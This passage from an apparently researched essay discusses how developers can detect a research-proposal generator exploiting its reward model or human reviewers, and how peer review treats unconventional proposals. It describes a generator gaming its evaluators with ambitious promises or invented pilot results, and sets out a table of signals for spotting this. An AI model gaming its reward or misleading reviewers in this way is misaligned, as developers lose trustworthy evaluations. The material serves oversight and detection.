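The panel can still approve ideas that don't work, so the developer also needs results from completed studies. The developer should carry out a random sample of the proposals that reviewers accepted and a random sample of those they rejected. If it carries out only accepted proposals, nobody can tell whether the rejected ones would have done just as well.

Si and colleagues' procedure is a good model. Neither the researchers who carry out the proposals nor the reviewers who judge the results should know the earlier verdicts. The researchers may adjust the details but must record every change. Si and colleagues excluded one idea because it was too vague to carry out without inventing the method. A developer checking for exploitation should instead count such a proposal as a failure, because its vagueness may be why it was approved.

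Including some human-written proposals helps separate exploitation from a general change in standards. Reviewers may be stricter about finished studies than about plans, which could explain why even the human ideas in Si and colleagues' study lost 0.6 points overall.

A sample of 20 accepted and 20 rejected proposals would cost about $115,000 at Si and colleagues' rates, excluding computing. They paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each project, and $50 for each review, which comes to about $2,900 per project. Individual reviews had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the projects' average scores vary as much, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the sample could show that accepted proposals are better only if they are much better.

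If a computer can test the proposals, AI agents can run cheap pilot experiments on a much larger sample, like those in Kanke's study. People should check some of the agents' work.

Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of completed studies. This would bring the reward closer to what the developer wants, but the developer has to keep some results out of training to be able to detect exploitation.

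### Which pattern signals exploitation

The developer now has four measures, and can tell which evaluator the generator is exploiting by where they diverge. The measure for the regular reviewers should count only their verdicts on randomly chosen proposals, because the mix of escalated proposals changes during training.

| Reward model's scores | Regular reviewers' verdicts | Separate panel's verdicts | Results of completed studies | Likely explanation |
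|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Rise | Improve | The proposals are getting better |
| Rise | Level or falling | Level or falling | Level or worse | The generator exploits the reward model |
| Rise | Rise | Level or falling | Level or worse | The generator exploits habits of the regular reviewers |
| Rise | Rise | Rise | Level or worse | The proposals persuade experts in general but do not lead to better research |

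A level line is weaker evidence than a falling one, because the generator may have stopped improving while its scores drift upwards. For completed studies, the developer should also look at the difference between accepted and rejected proposals. If that difference shrinks over time, the reviewers are becoming less able to tell good from bad, either because the generator has learned to mislead them or because the remaining differences are harder to see.

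Results from completed studies come late. Si and colleagues gave their researchers three months, and a generator can change a lot in that time. The separate panel therefore has to detect exploitation early, and the completed studies show whether the panel's judgments are reliable.

When the figures suggest exploitation, the developer should pause training and read the proposals that the reward model or the regular reviewers rated much higher than the panel did. If these share a feature, such as ambitious promises or invented pilot results, the regular reviewers can look for it in new proposals and supply labels for retraining. The developer should still keep the panel's verdicts out of the training data. After retraining, the developer can restart from a version of the generator from before the problem began and have the panel judge a fresh set of proposals.

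## Checking whether unconventional proposals survive

The checks in the previous section look for bad proposals that score well. Escalation was also meant to keep good proposals from failing because they are unfamiliar. An uncertainty penalty lowers proposal B's score without anyone reading it, while escalation sends B to an expert reviewer. But the reviewer, like the reward model, learned to judge research from earlier work. If reviewers mark down unfamiliar proposals, escalation only moves research conservatism from the reward model to the reviewers.

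### Novel proposals at a medical school

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how unconventional proposals fare in review, using a real grant competition at a US medical school. They received 150 proposals for research on hormone-related disease, each about six pages long and by a single author. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators, who did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. The 12 best proposals won $2,500 each and shaped a later round with $1 million in grants.

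To measure novelty, a librarian assigned each proposal about 12 keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what share of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in a database of 21 million articles. After they adjusted for the evaluator, the topic, the author's record and features such as length, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and at the low end of the novelty scale a little more novelty raised the score.

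The size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the difference was only 0.25 points, which chance could explain. The necessary data were available only for authors from the medical school, which left 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, a small number for so many adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues point out that adding adjustments generally made the estimate more negative, which counts against a hidden difference in quality as the explanation, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

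Their other finding is more secure because it rests on the random assignment. Evaluators were stricter with proposals close to their own field, scoring the closest about 0.9 points lower than the most distant. A specialist who compares an unfamiliar proposal with an established one from another field may therefore be harsher on the one they understand better. Taking both proposals from the same field is safer.

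### Novel papers at journals

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found no penalty for novelty in the records of 27,323 manuscripts at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured novelty by which journals each manuscript cited together. A manuscript counted as novel if its most unusual combinations were rare in the literature and as conventional if its typical combinations were common, so it could be both.

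The journals accepted 32% of these manuscripts on average. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. Papers that combined an unusual element with a familiar foundation generally did best.

Editors accounted for most of the preference for novelty. They sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, though those at the physics journals leaned towards novel work. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and 18.1 points more often at *Cell*, a leading biology journal. If a developer using an escalation system simply adopts the reviewers'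 verdict, nobody fills the editor's role.

Teplitskiy and colleagues could measure novelty only for manuscripts that were eventually published, and about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing from their data. If rejected novel papers are less likely than other rejected papers to be published elsewhere, the data overstate how often editors accept novel work.

### Why the findings differ

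Teplitskiy and colleagues favor Gross and Bergstrom's explanation that an idea can change experts' minds only if they currently think it is probably wrong. Results can overcome that doubt in a paper, but a proposal has none yet. Even unbiased evaluators could therefore favor novelty in finished papers and reject it in proposals, including those escalated to expert review.

TASTE doesn't fit this explanation, because its researchers also judged proposals without results, yet they tended to prefer the ones that AI models rated as more novel. Baig and colleagues also had the models rate which proposal in each pair a two-person team was more likely to finish. The researchers tended to prefer the other proposal, with correlations of −0.29 to −0.42, and so did the models when they gave their own preferences. Even if the 92 pairs were independent, a correlation of −0.29 would have a margin of error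 of almost ±0.2.

The results of TASTE and the medical school study may differ because the two studies cover different ranges of novelty. A single language model wrote all the TASTE proposals in answer to ordinary research questions, so few of them may be as novel as the top fifth of the medical proposals. Below that level, Boudreau and colleagues also found that novelty helped. If this explanation is right, reviewers would welcome a new variation on a known theme and still reject proposal B.

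A study of grant renewals suggests that "novel" and "risky" also need separating. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 cycles of the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth, using four measures of risk:

| Measure of risk | Difference in renewal rate |
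|---|---|
| The work overturned earlier research instead of building on it | −11.1 points |
| Results were extreme, either very successful or failures | −9.5 points |
| The researcher moved away from their own earlier work | −6.9 points |
| The topic differed from what others in the field studied | −4.0 points |

Grants for novel work, by contrast, were renewed at a higher rate. The study could not establish causes. It also measured risk from the results of the first grant, so part of the penalty may be a reaction to projects that had visibly failed.

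The studies also differ in who judged and what they had to lose:

| Study | What people judged | Who judged | What depended on it | Novel work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Proposals of about six pages | Medical researchers with 101 publications on average | Prizes and a grant round | Did worse if very novel |
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Renewals of existing grants | NIH panels | More years of funding | Did better, but risky work did worse |
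| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Finished papers | Reviewers and editors | Publication | Did better |
| Baig and colleagues | AI-written proposals of under 300 words | Researchers with up to four years in the field | No funding decision | Did better |

Reviewers may be more willing to take risks when a mistake has no consequences. The TASTE researchers knew that nobody would spend four months on their choice. A panel whose decision commits a laboratory's budget could behave more like an NIH panel.

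Two experiments suggest that scientists may be more cautious when they score a proposal than when they decide what to fund. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, showed reviewers mock comments on proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the proposals' strengths did, so a generator trained on such scores would learn to leave the risks out. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, had biomedical researchers choose among proposals with different sets of reviewer scores. Funding agencies usually go by the average score, but these researchers also valued disagreement among the reviewers.

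None of these studies tested how experts judge very unfamiliar proposals from a generator trained on those experts' verdicts. The closest evidence comes from research plans with money at stake, and it suggests that developers should expect some penalty for unfamiliarity until their own data show otherwise.

### How retraining can harden a rejection

A biased verdict does more damage in an escalation system than on a grant panel, because the reward model learns from it. In a hypothetical example, the generator writes ten proposals of a new kind each round, and four are better than the established proposals reviewers compare them with. Reviewers approve only two of those four and none of the other six.

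Suppose the reward model can't yet tell the good proposals of this kind from the bad ones, so it estimates one chance of approval for all of them. Starting with no information, a standard estimate is

Estimated chance = (1 + approvals) / (2 + reviews)

Standard deviation = √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / (reviews + 3))

The system escalates the proposals as long as the standard deviation is above 0.10. Otherwise, it rejects them if the estimate is below 50%.

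| Round | Estimate at the start | Standard deviation | Sent to reviewers | Approved | Good proposals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.29 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

By the third round, the reward model is confident, so it rejects all ten proposals and no reviewer sees them. It was trained on the verdicts of reviewers who missed half of the good proposals, and it now misses all of them. The generator then learns to stop writing this kind of proposal, which removes the last chance of correcting the mistake. An uncertainty penalty at least leaves the reward model uncertain, so the developer can lift the penalty later. Selecting proposals for review by expected gain would not help, because the reward model now predicts that a review would confirm the rejection.

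This can happen even with unbiased reviewers. If they approved exactly the four good proposals in every round, the estimate would settle at about 41%. The standard deviation would stay just above the cutoff for one more round, and in the fourth round the system would reject all ten. By then the reward model would have learned only that most proposals of this kind lose. Before letting the reward model reject any of them without review, the developer should check that it can tell the better ones from the worse ones.

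A trained model also removes the luck that helps unconventional ideas survive human review. If five independent panels each have a 20% chance of approving a proposal, at least one will approve it 67% of the time. Scientists use this when they send a rejected application to another funder. In the study of journal tiers by Gong and colleagues, agreement among fine-tuned models was 0.50–0.60, compared with 0.047 among the experts on the same scale. A second model trained on the same verdicts is therefore much less likely than a second person to approve a proposal that the first rejected.

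The simplest protection is to keep sending a few proposals of every rejected kind to reviewers who have not judged that kind before, however confident the reward model is. This prevents the rejection from becoming permanent, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the reviewers share.

### Letting one enthusiast decide

Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the panel. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in one program guarantee funding for one proposal. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of a similar "golden ticket". The reasoning is that averaging scores hides the opinion of a reviewer who has seen something the others missed.

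In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) tested this reasoning on 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang asked which rejected papers the conference should have added if it had accepted 10% more. One rule chose the papers whose highest score most exceeded their second-highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Another chose the papers with the highest average score. The papers chosen by average score later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those chosen by the first rule (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The first rule did about as well as a lottery among all the rejected papers.

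This is the best evidence on such rules so far, but it is not quite a test of a golden ticket. ICLR's reviewers didn't know when scoring that a high score could rescue a paper, and a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully. Average percentiles also hide rare successes. A rule that selects nine papers at the 30th percentile and one at the very top has an average of 37, which is worse than that of a rule that selects ten papers at the 45th.

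Disagreement among reviewers is also a poor sign of novelty. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores varied no more for very novel proposals than for others, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found the same for reviewers' recommendations. Reviewers may all dislike unfamiliar work, leaving it with no supporter.

A developer who tries the rule should give each reviewer very few tickets and run a pilot experiment on every proposal chosen with one. Reviewers must also be free to disagree. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013), an analysis of a National Science Foundation pilot, warns that bonuses for matching the group's verdict discourage reviewers from supporting high-risk proposals. This is a reason not to pay reviewers, or weight their verdicts, by how often they agree with the rest.

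### Lotteries and reserved shares

A partial lottery keeps expert review but draws at random among proposals that the experts cannot separate. The case for it is that rankings near the funding line depend heavily on who reviews the proposals. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 applications, in which 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes not have been funded with different reviewers. Only 9% of all applications would have been funded every time.

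Using a lottery to choose among proposals near the funding cutoff may sacrifice little. When extra money allowed a US heart and lung institute to fund 165 grants that its ranking would have excluded, their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the cutoff. In one of its programs, New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery to choose among proposals that pass a quality check, and applicants support it by about two to one. This shows that the method is acceptable to scientists, but not that it funds better research.

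A lottery corrects only a small bias against unfamiliar proposals. Suppose reviewers score proposals from 1 to 10 and the developer chooses at random among those between 5.5 and 6.5. An unfamiliar proposal that deserves a 6.5 but loses half a point still enters the draw at 6.0. If it loses two points, it scores 4.5 and is excluded. The developer should also record proposals in the draw as ties in the training data, so that the reward model doesn't learn a preference that the reviewers couldn't justify.

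Reserving places for unfamiliar proposals can offset a larger bias. If two of every ten projects must be unfamiliar, B competes for those places only with other unfamiliar proposals, and a penalty that hits all of them equally no longer affects its chances. But the penalty may not be equal. In the medical school experiment, it fell on the most novel proposals, so the least novel of the unfamiliar proposals would tend to win the reserved places.

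The NIH's experience suggests that a separate budget is not enough. In a chapter for Brookings (2023), Stephan and Franzoni note that the high-risk programs in the NIH director's office make up only a fraction of its funding. A more common type of grant is too small and short to encourage risky research, and scientists use it to prepare for an ordinary application. Stephan and Franzoni doubt that funders can meet their goals for high-risk research without changing how reviewers evaluate proposals.

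Applicants also adapt to cautious panels. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* describes grant proposals that contained high-risk elements only at the edges, where a failure would not endanger the project. Interviewees attributed this to highly selective peer review. A generator could similarly learn to add an exotic measurement to an ordinary study to win a reserved place. Reviewers can catch this by asking whether the project would still make sense without its unfamiliar part and, if it would, grouping it with the ordinary proposals.

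### Keeping tastes apart

Averaging the reviewers' verdicts can also eliminate a proposal that some of them would have chosen. Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% chance that each of two reviewers prefers proposal B to its rival, and a 20% chance for each of the other three. The average is 48%, so B loses, even though two reviewers would very likely prefer it. If each reviewer could choose one of five projects, B might well be among those chosen.

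Fan and colleagues' method for learning individual tastes could recover opposite preferences about the same pair of proposals. Some disagreements in TASTE came from weighing the same criteria differently, so such models have real differences to learn.

Separate models of each reviewer's taste are easier to use for selection than for training. If the developer trains a single generator and switches between these models from batch to batch, their influences largely average out. To keep the tastes distinct, the developer would need a separate generator for each reviewer, or one generator that takes an instruction specifying which reviewer's taste to follow.

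As with the golden ticket, one person's strong preference is not evidence that the research will succeed, and separate models don't correct a prejudice that every reviewer shares. A lottery near the funding line is the least risky of the four remedies because it only replaces choices that were already close to arbitrary. A reserved share does more for very unfamiliar proposals, but it will also fund more failures.

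### When caution is right

A rare success among unusual ideas can be worth more than everything lost on the failures, even though most unusual ideas fail and a reviewer who rejects them will usually be right. Suppose a conventional project has a 60% chance of a result worth 1 point, and an unfamiliar project has a 5% chance of a result worth 20 points. Their expected values are 0.6 and 1.0, so the unfamiliar project is the better choice. If its chance of success were only 2%, its expected value would be 0.4, and rejecting it would be correct. The unfamiliar project is better only if its chance of success is above 3%, and no reviewer can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell.

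Pairwise comparisons are badly suited to such cases. If someone carried out both projects many times, the conventional one would give the better result 57% of the time, the unfamiliar one would do so 5% of the time, and both would fail the remaining 38%. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the outcomes with a winner would give the unfamiliar project an 8% chance of winning and a score 2.4 points lower, although its expected value is higher. Comparisons record how often one project beats another, but not by how much. Reviewers should therefore also estimate how likely a project is to work and, separately, how much it would matter if it did.

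There is some evidence that risky research does get rewarded. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that citation counts vary more for novel papers than for others, and that recognition of novel papers often comes late and from other fields. In the NIH data, the riskier grants that won renewal went on to produce papers that patents cited more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt still accept that society may benefit from a higher bar for risky projects, but they argue that the present bar may be too high, especially in new areas.

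The number of projects matters too. A developer who funds ten projects, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 60% chance that all of them fail, while one who funds a hundred has less than a 1% chance. A large funder can therefore take risks that would ruin a small laboratory.

All this evidence comes from ideas that scientists were willing to put their names to. A generator's unfamiliar proposals also include ones like C, which are unusual because the generator learned during training to exploit a weakness in the reward model. A generator's unfamiliar proposals could therefore succeed much less often than the scientists' ideas did, so a developer can't use the history of science to decide how cautious to be.

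### Following proposals from draft to result

To find out whether unfamiliar proposals survive, the developer has to count them at every stage and compare the counts with what happens when someone carries them out. The definition of "unfamiliar" has to stay fixed, so the developer can't use the reward model's own uncertainty, which falls with retraining. By that measure, all ten proposals in the last round of the three-round example would count as familiar, and the records would no longer show the problem. A measure like the keyword pairs of Boudreau and colleagues avoids this if the proposals are always compared with the literature from before training began. Someone should also read a sample, since strange vocabulary can make an ordinary idea look new.

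The developer then records how many proposals pass each stage, as in this invented example:

| Stage | Familiar proposals that pass | Unfamiliar proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model accepts or escalates the proposal | 50% | 50% |
| Reviewers approve it, if they read it | 50% | 20% |
| The developer carries it out, if reviewers approved it | 10% | 10% |

The reviewers account for the whole difference here. The figure for familiar proposals in the second row comes from the random sample of confidently scored ones, because reviewers never see the rest. Proposals still waiting for review should be counted separately. If the 50% for unfamiliar proposals in the first row falls after each retraining, the reward model may be reinforcing the reviewers' rejections.

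An overall acceptance rate would not show the stage at which unconventional proposals are rejected. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study that found a bias at the European Research Council against applicants with a record of very high-risk research. The bias arose mainly in the first stage, when panel members saw only a brief description of the project and the applicant's CV. Escalated proposals are often just as brief, so reviewers might judge an unfamiliar idea more fairly if they saw a longer version.

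A low approval rate for unfamiliar proposals doesn't prove bias, because those proposals may be worse. To check, the developer should carry out random samples of the approved and rejected proposals, covering both familiar and unfamiliar work. If 30% of the rejected unfamiliar proposals succeed, compared with 15% of the rejected familiar ones, reviewers are probably holding unfamiliar work to too high a standard. The comparison is fairest among proposals near the approval threshold, because if unfamiliar proposals vary more in quality, the average success rates of all approved or rejected proposals can differ even when reviewers apply the same standard. A partial lottery supplies suitable cases because it selects at random among proposals near the threshold.

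Such a test would need about 120 projects in each group to reliably tell a 30% success rate from a 15% one, which would cost around $700,000 at the rates Si and colleagues paid. Rare successes are harder to detect, since telling a 5% success rate from a 2% one takes nearly 600 projects in each group. Successes can also take years to show. According to Social Science Space, moderately novel papers were significantly more likely to be among the most cited only after at least nine years.

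The developer can compare remedies much sooner. In another chapter for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposes that the NIH test reforms to its peer review in randomized trials. A developer can do this without an agency's permission by randomly assigning each unfamiliar proposal to the ordinary procedure, a lottery or a reserved place. Within months, the approval rates and pilot results would show which procedure approves more unfamiliar proposals and whether the additional ones work.
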